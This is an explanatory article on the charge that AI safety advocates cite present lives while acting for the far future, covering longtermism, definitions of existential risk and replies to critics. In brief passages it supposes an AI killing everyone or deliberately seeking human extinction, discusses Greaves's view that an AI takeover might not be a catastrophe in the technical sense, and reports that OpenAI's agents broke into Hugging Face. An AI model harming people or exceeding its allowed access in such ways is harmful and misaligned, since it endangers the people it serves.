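# Do AI safety advocates cite present lives while acting for the far future? The motte-and-bailey charge and the replies

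## Background: longtermism, existential risk and the motte-and-bailey

Many people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, warn that the technology could kill everyone now alive. Some critics reply that this is not why they work on it. In a typical exchange from 2025, the philosopher Émile Torres responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the book as arguing that the big AI companies are trying to build systems smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Torres wrote in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that the two men "don't actually care about whether our species goes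 extinct" and are motivated by the hope of a far future full of posthuman minds, which the book leaves out. Torres agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, but disputes their motive for warning about it.

In a broader version of the charge, critics say AI safety advocates talk to the public about present lives but set their priorities by the vast population that might exist later. The critics call this a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim in place of the bold one a person acts on. Advocates reply that concern for present people and concern for future people are separate reasons, and that the danger to living people is enough by itself.

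### The main terms

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. An effective altruist might ask, for example, whether $1,000 would do more good spent on malaria nets or given as cash to poor families. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (Slow Boring, 2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias writes that the movement began as a push to make people give more and compare charities by what they achieve per dollar. He contrasts this with giving to the National Aquarium in Baltimore, where a wall lists donors to the fish display. He adds that EA people and institutions took up other causes over time, including AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is more critical, and includes in its definition of the movement a "narrow view of human reason" drawn from decision theory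 and economics.

Longtermism holds that protecting the interests of future generations is *a* key moral priority of our time, while strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key moral priority. A longtermist might want governments to spend more on preventing pandemics partly for the sake of people born in 2300, and still care as much about hospitals. A strong longtermist would fund a small reduction in the chance of extinction before funding a hospital. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the EA movement, gave both definitions in a comment on a forum post by the blogger Scott Alexander, *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). AlgorithmWatch also uses the hospital example, but defines plain "longtermism" as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions. An advocate and a critic can therefore use the same word in good faith for claims of quite different strength.

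In 2019, as Torres (2022) recounts in *Selling "longtermism"*, MacAskill wrote that the stronger view was "probably right" but favoured the weaker definition. The weaker idea, he wrote, appealed to much of the public and to policymakers, and would achieve most of what he wanted. Torres regards this as marketing. In the 2022 comment, MacAskill added that he is more confident of the weaker claim and that the strong one recommends the same actions most of the time. These reasons are compatible with the earlier ones. A person can honestly prefer to promote the claim they are surest of, though MacAskill plainly did consider which version the public would accept.

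The estimated value of reducing extinction risk can depend heavily on whether future people are counted. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a 2021 essay by Torres in Current Affairs, quotes a calculation by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. If 100 trillion people are still to live, a project that lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (one chance in 100 million) is worth a million lives. That is the far-future case for reducing such risks. The present-people case counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, which makes the same project worth 80 lives. Both cases favor the project, but the far-future case values it more than 12,000 times as highly.

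Extinction risk is the risk that every human dies, for example from an engineered virus. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. One example is a nuclear war that kills most people but leaves enough to rebuild. People often use "existential risk" to mean extinction risk, but the technical sense also includes other permanent losses of humanity's potential.

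The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought most people would rate the two as nearly equally bad. Somebody who counts only the living has good reason to agree, since at today's population the first war would kill some 7.9 billion people and the second about 80 million more. (Yglesias, who retells the example, gives the first figure as 99.9%, but his count of 70 million survivors fits 99%.) Parfit thought the second war would be far worse, because survivors of the first could repopulate the Earth and carry on for thousands of years. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, reasoned similarly when he called even the breakdown of global civilisation "a potentially recoverable setback", a phrase that Torres quotes with some horror.

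Some people deny that it is a loss when someone never comes to exist. On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so creating extra happy people adds no value in itself. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, nobody is worse off on this view. Torres's essay appeals to the same intuition with two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 100 trillion unborn people will come to exist. By the Greaves and MacAskill arithmetic the buttons are equally good, but Torres hopes that readers would not choose between them by tossing a coin. A person-affecting view would explain that reluctance. But even on this view, an AI that killed everyone in 2040 would still harm billions of particular people, and someone with no interest in creating future generations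 can object on their behalf.

### The motte-and-bailey

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005) coined the term "motte-and-bailey" in *The vacuity of postmodernist methodology* for a habit he found in postmodernist writing. The name comes from a type of medieval castle. The bailey is a stretch of pleasant land where the defenders want to be, but the ditch around it keeps out only a light attack. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but very hard to capture. When raiders press hard, the defenders retreat to the tower until the raiders give up, then return to the land. In argument, the bailey is a position that a person wants to hold but can barely defend, and the motte is an easily defended position that the person does not much want.

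Shackel's first example of the motte-and-bailey is Michel Foucault's remarks on truth. Foucault makes startling claims, such as that truth is already power, and then explains that by "truth" he means a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Under that definition, the startling claims become ordinary remarks about institutions. Foucault switches between two meanings of one word, but the manoeuvre does not depend on ambiguity, since a person can also switch between two differently worded claims.

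Alexander brought the idea to a much wider readership with Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). One of his examples is a seller of quack medicine who tells patients that a treatment will cure their cancer. When a sceptic asks for evidence, the seller answers that sick people need hope, and that even a placebo can relieve stress and help them feel cared for. The sceptic can hardly deny this, but it isn't evidence that the treatment cures cancer. Once the sceptic has gone, the seller repeats the original claim to the next patient as if the reply had settled the matter.

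A motte-and-bailey has three features: both claims belong to one speaker or one doctrine, one claim is much stronger than the other, and the defender retreats to the weaker claim when challenged and later returns to the stronger. If the seller in the story had changed the label to "may bring comfort" and left it that way, that would have been a correction. A nurse down the corridor who had only ever offered the treatment for comfort would not be open to the charge either.

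The first of these needs care when the charge is against a whole movement. Shackel's 2014 post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, *Motte and Bailey Doctrines*, considers the common defence that one set of people asserts the bold claim and another set the modest one. He accepted this defence against an accusation of fallacy, since a fallacy is a fault in a single argument. But a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of propositions, and people who profess the same doctrine can protect one another, some advancing the bold part while others defend the safe part. Whether AI safety advocates share a doctrine in this sense is an open question, since a parent who fears for her children and a philosopher who counts 100 trillion future lives may want the same law without professing the same doctrine.

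In the dispute over AI, critics say that safety advocates' bailey is the priority of the far future and their motte is the plea that AI could kill people alive today. This motte does not fit Shackel's definition perfectly, because a motte is supposed to be dull and close to undeniable, and Yglesias calls it "a very controversial claim" that current AI research has a significant chance of causing human extinction within 20 to 40 years. He does find it uncontroversial that people should try hard to prevent extinction if it is likely.

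Advocates can also accuse their critics of using what Alexander calls the weak man, which means attacking a real but unrepresentative opponent. His essay pairs this with the motte-and-bailey. Two people who know both terms can trade accusations indefinitely, one for defending a movement by its safest claim and the other for attacking it through its most extreme member. Alexander recommends dropping the label and naming the exact proposition under debate.

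### The parties

Torres, the most persistent of the critics, is a former longtermist who held a visiting post at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for some months. With the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, Torres popularised the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies, including longtermism and effective altruism, that the two say share roots and aims. The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023) brought general readers Torres's view that longtermism is "really dangerous". Some people inside the movement are uneasy too. Torres quotes Peter Singer, one of the best-known effective altruists, who worried that a focus on existential risk can shrink present problems "to almost nothing".

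The main funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which assesses charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017. By its own account, it has helped the couple give away over $4 billion and has funded AI safety since 2015. One recipient is Redwood Research. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the largest share of the couple's giving so far has gone to global health, which is evidence against the view that they care only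 about the far future. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn alongside Moskovitz as a funder of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

The best-known career adviser is 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded to help young people choose work that does good. It initially urged many of them to take highly paid jobs and give the money away. Effective altruists conduct much of their internal debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where MacAskill wrote his 2019 post on definitions and his 2022 comment. Torres describes the forum as a place for effective altruists to talk to each other, not to the public. But outsiders can read it, so critics can compare what advocates write there with what they tell the public.

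## What the critics claim, and what would make it true

The critics agree that warnings about human extinction leave something out, but they disagree about whether anybody is hiding it. Torres's 2022 essay on the selling of longtermism alleges that the movement grows by "cold-blooded strategizing, marketing ploys and manipulation" and hides the parts of its worldview that might put people off. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), mostly objects to longtermism itself, which she thinks deflects attention from people and animals who are suffering now. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), have "no doubt" that philosophers like MacAskill mean well, but worry that the view's dubious implications "are easy to hide behind the shield of admirable sentiments".

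Torres later applied the charge to AI, writing in Salon (2023) that when people in the TESCREAL group talk about avoiding human extinction, they "don't mean what you might think". Torres explains the reasoning in an interview, ZNetwork's *Tech capitalists don't care about humans, literally*. In the TESCREAL worldview as Torres describes it, people matter as containers of value, so the goal is to fill the universe with trillions of digital people. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* says Silicon Valley billionaires "intentionally muddle" public conversation about extinction.

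Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, makes a different accusation in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. She writes that the founders of EA "planned – from day one – to mislead donors and new members" by drawing them in with efforts against global poverty, such as malaria nets, and then leading them to AI. If she is right, the movement recruited people dishonestly, but that wouldn't show that anyone's stated fear of being killed by AI is a pretext.

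### Four claims inside the charge

The critics conflate four claims: that advocates use one word in two senses, that their stated reason is not what motivates them, that they recruit newcomers with one cause and then switch them to another, and that they present themselves differently to different audiences. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

A critic who wants to show that advocates use a word in two senses needs to find an argument of theirs that works only if the word changes meaning partway through. Torres's best candidates, in Truthdig, are "humanity" and "extinction". Some academics distinguish terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. If the last human died in 2200 after creating digital successors, that would be terminal but not final extinction. Torres argues that Yudkowsky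 and Soares mind only the final kind. Some evidence supports this in the case of Yudkowsky, who has said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. He added that this isn't the choice people face.

But the disaster in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is extinction in both senses. The AI kills everyone, and what replaces them is "something bleak". The book's warning holds in either sense. The double meaning would be harmful if the book used people's fear of dying to win support for a policy that was good for posthumans and bad for humans.

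Whether a person acts for the reason they state depends on their crux, the belief that would change their decision if it changed. Suppose an AI safety researcher would go back to working on malaria if she stopped counting future people. Her public appeals to present lives would be true but would not explain her choice. The critics' claim fails for anyone who does the same work without counting future people. *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such a case. It disagrees with several moral views that effective altruists often use to justify longtermism, but says this has "basically no important implications for my actions".

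Torres offers a footnote from a 2024 report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as evidence of a hidden reason. The footnote says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. Torres says the book leaves this out. Wanting a technology eventually is compatible with fearing that it will kill people now. A doctor may look forward to a new drug and still oppose selling it before the trials. The institute also published the footnote under its own name. The omission does matter to a reader who, like Torres, wants a permanent ban, because that reader and the book's authors would disagree once the authors thought the technology was safe.

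A planned switch of causes is hard to prove. Weiss-Blatt cites the movement's 2017 survey, which found that new members typically start with poverty and branch out later. A planned switch would produce that pattern, but so would good arguments for working on AI that most people hadn't heard before joining. Distinguishing these explanations requires records from the time that show what the recruiters intended and what they told people. For much of this evidence, Weiss-Blatt relies on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman. Introductory material that named both causes from the start would count against the charge, as would evidence that the recruiters changed their own minds along the way.

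The switch can also happen within AI work. Effective altruists have discussed an imaginary case in which Alice gets Bob to care about advanced AI by mentioning racial discrimination and military use. She then sets him to work on training AI systems from human feedback. If this work does little about discrimination or weapons, it serves a different purpose from the one that persuaded him. Alice may not have noticed the difference.

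The claim that advocates speak differently to different audiences is the easiest to establish and often the least damaging. A doctor can describe an illness differently to a colleague and to a patient without misleading either. To show wrongdoing, a critic has to show that the private version contradicts the public one, or that the speaker deliberately left out something that would have changed the audience's mind.

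Torres's main example is digital people. In a 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that there could be some 10<sup>45</sup> of them in the Milky Way, living in virtual worlds. MacAskill's popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) mentions digital minds only as possible replacements for human workers. When a Reddit user asked him about this, he said he had "really wanted" to discuss the subject but ran out of space, and he linked to a paper on it. Torres guesses that he feared the idea would sound too strange. That's plausible, and far fewer people read the Reddit thread than the book. But it is still a guess, and MacAskill would be unlikely to link to a paper on the subject if he were determined to hide it.

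Torres makes a similar guess about the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. According to Torres, Ord chose odds that were alarming enough to attract money but not so bad that people would give up. Torres cites no statement by Ord to support this. The essay also quotes the philosopher Simon Knutsson's impression that some people in the field seem willing to say whatever serves their goals. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't identify a false one.

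Weiss-Blatt's better evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who helps manage a fund for long-term causes. He wrote that he would drop nearly all the movement's other work if doing so didn't break "implicit promises" the movement had made to the outside world. Techdirt presents this as a wish to protect the movement's image, but keeping a promise is a different and more respectable motive. Still, Habryka says plainly that without the promises he would see little reason for effective altruists to keep working on poverty, which supports the charge that the public cause was not his own priority.

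### Weak and strong longtermism

An older form of the charge is not specific to AI. In it, the modest claim is that future people matter, and the bold one is strong longtermism. In Current Affairs, Torres argues that longtermism goes "way beyond" the observation that society should care about future generations no less than present ones.

An early draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, contains the boldest statement of the view. They write that one can often begin evaluating an action by ignoring "all the effects contained in the first 100 (or even 1000) years". Short-run effects then "act as little more than tie-breakers". On this view, a foundation with fifty proposals would first pick the three or four with the best effects on the very distant future, and only then ask which of those would do most for people alive today.

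Critics have made the passage sound worse than it is. *Against longtermism* says it tells people they "should simply ignore" short-term consequences, which omits the words "in the first instance" and "often". The draft can hardly mean that the near term has no bearing on a decision, because an action can affect the year 3000 only through its effects on the years before it. But even on a charitable reading, the passage gives the suffering of living people very little weight of its own.

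This gives the critics their best argument about AI. Suppose an AI killed everyone in 2040. All 8 billion deaths would fall within the first hundred years, so someone who followed the draft's method would set them aside at first and count the people who would have lived later. If 100 trillion lives were still to come, the 8 billion deaths would be about 0.008% of the loss. If that person then cited only the 8 billion in public, the reason given would be true but would have had almost no effect on the decision. To prove the accusation, a critic would have to find someone who decides this way and conceals it.

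The draft is also a poor guide to the final view, since the main claims changed considerably between versions. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) has a section on "cluelessness", the problem that people may be unable to tell how their actions will affect the distant future. The view was still bold. *Summary*, Elliott Thornley's short guide to the 2021 paper, reports the paper's claim that widespread adoption of strong longtermism would change much of what people prioritise.

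That is compatible with MacAskill's remark that the strong view recommends the same actions as the weak one most of the time, because the two statements make different comparisons. Thornley's guide compares strong longtermism with what the world does now, while MacAskill compares it with weak longtermism "on the current margin", meaning the next dollar or hour of work. If governments spend very little on preventing engineered pandemics, both views favour spending more. They disagree only after a great deal of spending, when a weak longtermist would turn back to hospitals and a strong one would keep funding prevention. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, which tentatively proposes giving the near and far future about equal weight, asks why anyone should prefer the strong view at all. The strong view adds nothing if it never changes a decision, and where the two views do differ, the essay finds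 most of the differences worrying.

Both sides can use MacAskill's reasons for promoting the weaker claim. In his 2022 comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, he wrote that plans make him nervous unless they promote what "we fundamentally believe or care about", or a weaker version that is "on track" to it. A critic could fairly say that "on track" treats the weaker claim as a step toward the stronger one. But he said this publicly, gave the two views separate names, and published a paper under his name defending the stronger one.

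A motte-and-bailey also requires someone to retreat to a more defensible claim when challenged. Torres's closest example is a 2022 NPR interview that mentioned Torres's criticisms and in which MacAskill spoke of critics "attacking a straw man". This was a retreat if the criticism was aimed at strong longtermism, which MacAskill had called "probably right", but a fair complaint if it was aimed at a view he has never held, such as sacrificing billions of living people for a tiny reduction in risk. Torres quotes only the phrase, which isn't enough to show which criticism MacAskill meant.

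The older charge has more force against the modest claim itself, because "future people matter" can mean two things. Most people accept that whoever is alive in 5,000 years shouldn't have to deal with our nuclear waste. It does not follow that there ought to be more people alive then. Crary describes the dividing line as the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that what matters morally is how well people live, not how many there are. She writes that longtermists reject it. A speaker who won an audience over with the nuclear waste example, and then treated the audience as having agreed that trillions of extra people should exist, would be doing what Shackel described.

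Critics blur the line between weak and strong longtermism too. Crary writes that longtermists regard threats to humanity's survival as "a moral priority, if not *the* moral priority". The phrase combines MacAskill's two definitions, so a reader can't tell which longtermists hold which view.

### Charging a group

Suppose the mother who fears for her children campaigns against AI companies, and the philosopher who counts 100 trillion future lives advises a foundation to fund her campaign. Neither has equivocated, because neither has changed position. On Shackel's account, critics could accuse the two of a motte-and-bailey together only if they share a doctrine.

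A critic could test the charge by asking the mother what she thinks of the philosopher's view. If she says it is nonsense and she would campaign anyway, the two are merely allies. If she says everyone in the campaign agrees with him but the public would never listen, the critics have a case. An organisation is easier to test, because the same few people usually approve both its public statements and its budget.

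The philosopher may benefit from the mother's appeal, but benefiting from an honest argument is not dishonest. Carnegie Council gives a related example of a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does harm now and might one day wipe out humanity. He pays for research on extinction so that the public and governments will worry less about the present harms. The researchers he funds could believe everything they write, in which case any deception would be his.

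The TESCREAL label makes it easy for a critic to take a quotation from one person and apply it to everyone in the group. Torres does this in Truthdig with Yudkowsky's remark that a transhumanist future was "always the point" for everyone who had been in the field a long time. The remark is good evidence about Yudkowsky and some evidence about his early colleagues, but little evidence about a programmer who joined in 2024 because she was afraid of dying. A critic can avoid this problem by naming one person and showing what that person said to whom, as Torres does with MacAskill's two definitions.

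### The replies to Torres

Torres's 2021 essays drew long replies from defenders of longtermism, some of whom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. They complained mainly of selective quotation. In Current Affairs, for instance, Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should fill the first four places on a list of priorities, but leaves out the words that begin his sentence, "for standard utilitarians". Torres answered that the target was the view Bostrom had set out, whoever held it. That's reasonable in a criticism of a doctrine, but the defenders are right that a reader of the essay would think Bostrom was giving his own advice.

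They are also right about another passage. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of a global collapse that humanity survives as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but omits the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that people should perhaps view both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Bostrom still thinks the existential catastrophe is different in kind, but the omitted sentence makes it much harder to read him as indifferent to the massacre.

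The dispute over Nick Beckstead is more evenly balanced. In his 2013 dissertation, Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because workers in rich countries produce and innovate more. Torres quotes the passage in full, including that qualification, and says that longtermism on this reading supports white supremacy. Defenders reply that other things are not equal, since saving a life costs much less in a poor country. They add that Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to charities that fight global poverty while he was a graduate student living on about $20,000 a year. A critic may still find the passage alarming, but his giving shows that a person can hold a theory about the far future and spend his own money on people alive now.

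Defenders also point to Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which Torres cites as a leading statement of longtermism. Ord argues there that an existential catastrophe would be horrific by familiar moral standards, even counting only the lives it would cut short, and then makes the far-future case. Publishing both arguments in one book is hard to reconcile with the idea that longtermists give the public one reason and keep the other to themselves.

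A broader reply is that Torres attacks a technological utopia of space colonies and digital minds and calls it longtermism. This reply works for the weak definition of longtermism, which doesn't require space colonies or digital minds. It works less well for Bostrom's writings, which Torres had named as a target. One defender conceded that some early longtermists had overemphasized the utopia. Torres accused a defender of a conflict of interest because she worked for Bostrom. She did work for him, but anyone can find Bostrom's missing words in his papers.

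These replies came before Torres's 2022 essay on marketing, so they don't answer its point about MacAskill's choice of definition.

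## How the term "existential risk" carries two meanings

For critics who accuse AI safety advocates of using one term in two senses, "existential risk" is a better example than "humanity" or "extinction". Most listeners probably take it to mean a risk that everyone dies. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it more broadly, as a risk where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second kind of outcome includes disasters that kill nobody.

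### The technical definitions

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal, "endurable" risk because the owner can recover. A fatal car crash is personal and "terminal". An existential risk is terminal for all of humanity. Bostrom also counts life in prison as terminal for a person, because the prisoner survives but can no longer live the life he hoped for. Similarly, the definition of existential risk includes the loss of humanity's "potential" because humanity could survive and still lose the future it might have had.

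He divided existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", the only kind that fits the ordinary meaning well, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, a stage at which technology has transformed people or given them successors. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but realises very little of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

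In 2013 Bostrom revised the definition to cover threats of "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that the definition needs a word like "premature" because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. The word "desirable" requires a judgement about which futures are good. Cremer and Kemp explain in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that Bostrom's answer was "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. On this view, never reaching it would be an existential catastrophe.

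In *The Precipice*, Ord describes existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way to lose that potential, but Ord lists two others. Civilization could collapse and never recover, or it could survive "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be an example.

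A term this broad is useful because, as Greaves points out, researchers worry about permanent dictatorship or permanent poverty at least as much as about extinction, and need a way to discuss them together. She has "some sympathy" with people who think "existential" is the wrong word, but she keeps it for continuity with earlier work.

Many people in the field use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction. In an early IEET piece, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres called Bostrom's definition "idiosyncratic" and observed that the term more often refers to the end of our species, citing its use on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A review article, *Extinction of the human species*, gives Bostrom's wider definition but treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable for its own purposes. An advocate who says "existential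 risk" and means extinction may therefore be following common usage.

### Four cases

The two meanings agree when everybody dies and leaves no successors. They can disagree in other cases.

| What happens | Does everyone die? | Is it an existential catastrophe in the technical sense? |
|---|---|---|
| All humans die and leave no successors | Yes | Yes |
| 99% of people die and the rest recover | Nearly | No |
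| Nobody dies, but progress stops for good | No | Yes for Bostrom, less clearly for Ord |
| Digital successors peacefully replace humans | Humans die out, but without violence | Not if the successors flourish |

Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived sustainably and as equals for the next billion years without any major new technology, this would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone next year. The definition doesn't imply that the two are equally bad, but a mother who worries that AI will kill her children would be delighted with the billion years of peace. On Ord's definition, whether the peaceful future is an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity's potential is, since humanity has not gone extinct, civilization has not collapsed, and the world is not obviously a dystopia.

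Suppose people gradually stop having children, live out their lives, and leave the Earth to happy and wise digital minds. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord saying that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. It also quotes Bostrom's view that if our species changed into a different one, this need not be "in any sense a catastrophe".

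Greaves applies the same reasoning to AI. If AI replaced humans as the dominant species, she writes, that need not be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view", provided that the AI was intelligent and sentient. In a footnote she adds that even a takeover by an AI that felt nothing, together with human extinction, might not be one if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Greaves is working out what a term should mean, not recommending a takeover. But her reasoning implies that an AI could kill everyone alive without causing an existential catastrophe in the technical sense, which would surprise most people who know the term from the news.

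### Parfit's comparison

The case of 99% deaths is a nuclear war that Parfit compared with peace and with a war that kills everyone. *Derek Parfit*, a forum reference entry, reports that he thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the 99% war and extinction.

Whether they are right depends on whether future people count. If only living people count, the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as the step from that war to extinction. If we also count the 100 trillion future people who will be born if the survivors recover, the step from the war to extinction loses about 12,600 times as many lives as the step from peace to the war.

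For anyone alive today, a war that kills 99% of people is almost as dangerous as one that kills everyone, so "this could kill you" is about equally true of both. But the first war is not "existential" in the technical sense if humanity recovers. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He was hardly indifferent to the victims, since he also wrote that an endurable risk can be unacceptable and very serious. But on his definition, the deaths of living people do not by themselves make a disaster existential. Greaves writes that when researchers classify something as an existential catastrophe, they are "primarily thinking" of its effects across the whole of the future, although she adds that the direct harm is large "by any normal standards".

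The comparison also depends on whether the survivors would recover. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user titotal asked why the survivors of a deadly virus wouldn't rebuild, since they could still learn to read. Another user, Pablo, replied that a few thousand people would remain vulnerable for a long time, and that the danger would add up until their numbers recovered. A virus that spared only some remote villages might well be an existential catastrophe if Pablo is right, but probably wouldn't be if titotal is, even though the virus would kill the same number of people in either case.

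### The techno-utopian ideal

Cremer and Kemp criticised the definitions from inside the field in *Democratising Risk*, written when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the usual definitions come from a "techno-utopian approach" that combines strong longtermism, transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanism sees value in using technology to move beyond present human biology. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. In their view the definitions are "all fixated on future value", and the tragedy to avert is the loss of that value rather than the suffering or death of people who already exist.

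Cremer and Kemp concede that Ord's definition seems more neutral, because he doesn't specify what humanity's potential is. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell which risks threaten humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They also think Ord's own idea of it is apparent. For instance, he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they don't see why somebody who mainly values freedom or equality should agree. They say Bostrom at least stated his transhumanist values openly, which makes it easier for readers to reject them.

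The objection is strong against Bostrom's idea of technological maturity. It also matters for AI, because under his definition a permanent ban on advanced AI could itself be an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity from reaching technological maturity. Someone who only wanted to stay alive would have no such reason to oppose a ban.

But a person can give the future enormous weight without being a techno-utopian who hopes for space colonies or digital minds. Someone might want Earth to support 8 billion ordinary humans for another 100,000 years, and count each future person as worth 1% of a living one. If people live for 80 years, that makes 10 trillion future people, who together count for as much as 100 billion living ones, more than twelve times the present population. This person would have strong reason to make human survival a priority. But they would also be giving more weight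 to future people than to everyone now alive, so the example doesn't help an advocate whom critics accuse of hiding that view.

Cremer and Kemp, who criticize longtermist definitions, propose studying the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth wanting. They think most people could agree that extinction is bad, even if they disagree about everything else. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Cremer and Kemp thus accept that a person can oppose extinction without relying on longtermism.

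The separation would also prevent a common error. Cremer and Kemp report that journalists repeatedly describe Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction. His figure also includes permanent collapse and dystopia, so those articles lead readers to overestimate how likely he thinks extinction is. The journalists make the mistake, but experts make it easy when they say "existential risk" in interviews without explaining the term.

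### "It might kill you"

When Alexander compared "longtermism" and "existential risk" in his 2022 post, one reader objected that both terms refer to the long-term future. An existential risk is a risk to humanity's long-term potential, even if the threat itself is near. For example, an AI built in 2030 could destroy a future that would have lasted millions of years. On this view, an advocate who says "existential risk" instead of "longtermism" is still openly appealing to the long-term future, because it is part of the definition.

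That's correct for an audience that knows the definition. People who don't know it will hear only that everyone might die, and the change of words makes a large difference to them. The same reader saw this problem and suggested that anyone warning that AI may kill people now alive should avoid both terms and speak of an imminent risk of human extinction.

A forum user called Arepo made a harsher objection. In November 2023 Barnes had worried that effective altruist organisations were replacing "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risks" for public relations reasons, which he wrote felt "somewhat deceptive" if their motives hadn't changed. Arepo answered that the earlier talk of existential risk was "substantially more dishonest". Posts such as Alexander's had recommended the term on the grounds that the danger might kill you and everyone you know. Arepo called this "very misleading" if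 the speaker takes seriously only disasters that kill everybody. Arepo estimated that effective altruists typically call a disaster existential only if about 0.01% of people or fewer survive, which today would be 800,000 people.

Suppose a fundraiser tells a woman that an engineered virus might kill her family, and she gives him $1,000. He can spend it on preventing a virus that would kill 99% of people or one that would kill everyone. The 99% virus is a hundred times as likely, and the money would reduce either danger by the same proportion. She would want him to work on the 99% virus. If he counts 100 trillion future people and expects the survivors to recover, he will work on the virus that would kill everyone, so what he told her was true but a poor guide to how he would use her money.

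This gap is probably narrower for AI than for viruses, which don't seek out the last survivors. Pablo pointed out in the same thread that a catastrophe might involve an agent, human or otherwise, that deliberately works towards extinction. If a superintelligent AI did that, there might be no survivors to recover, and a disaster that killed the listener would usually kill everybody else too.

Advocates can also reply that many of their public warnings, including the one-sentence statement that leading AI researchers and executives signed in 2023, use the word "extinction", which has one meaning for an ordinary listener. Torres's distinction between terminal and final extinction makes no difference to someone who would die in either. An advocate who believes that AI could kill everyone is being honest when he says so, even if he also cares about people who might live in a million years.

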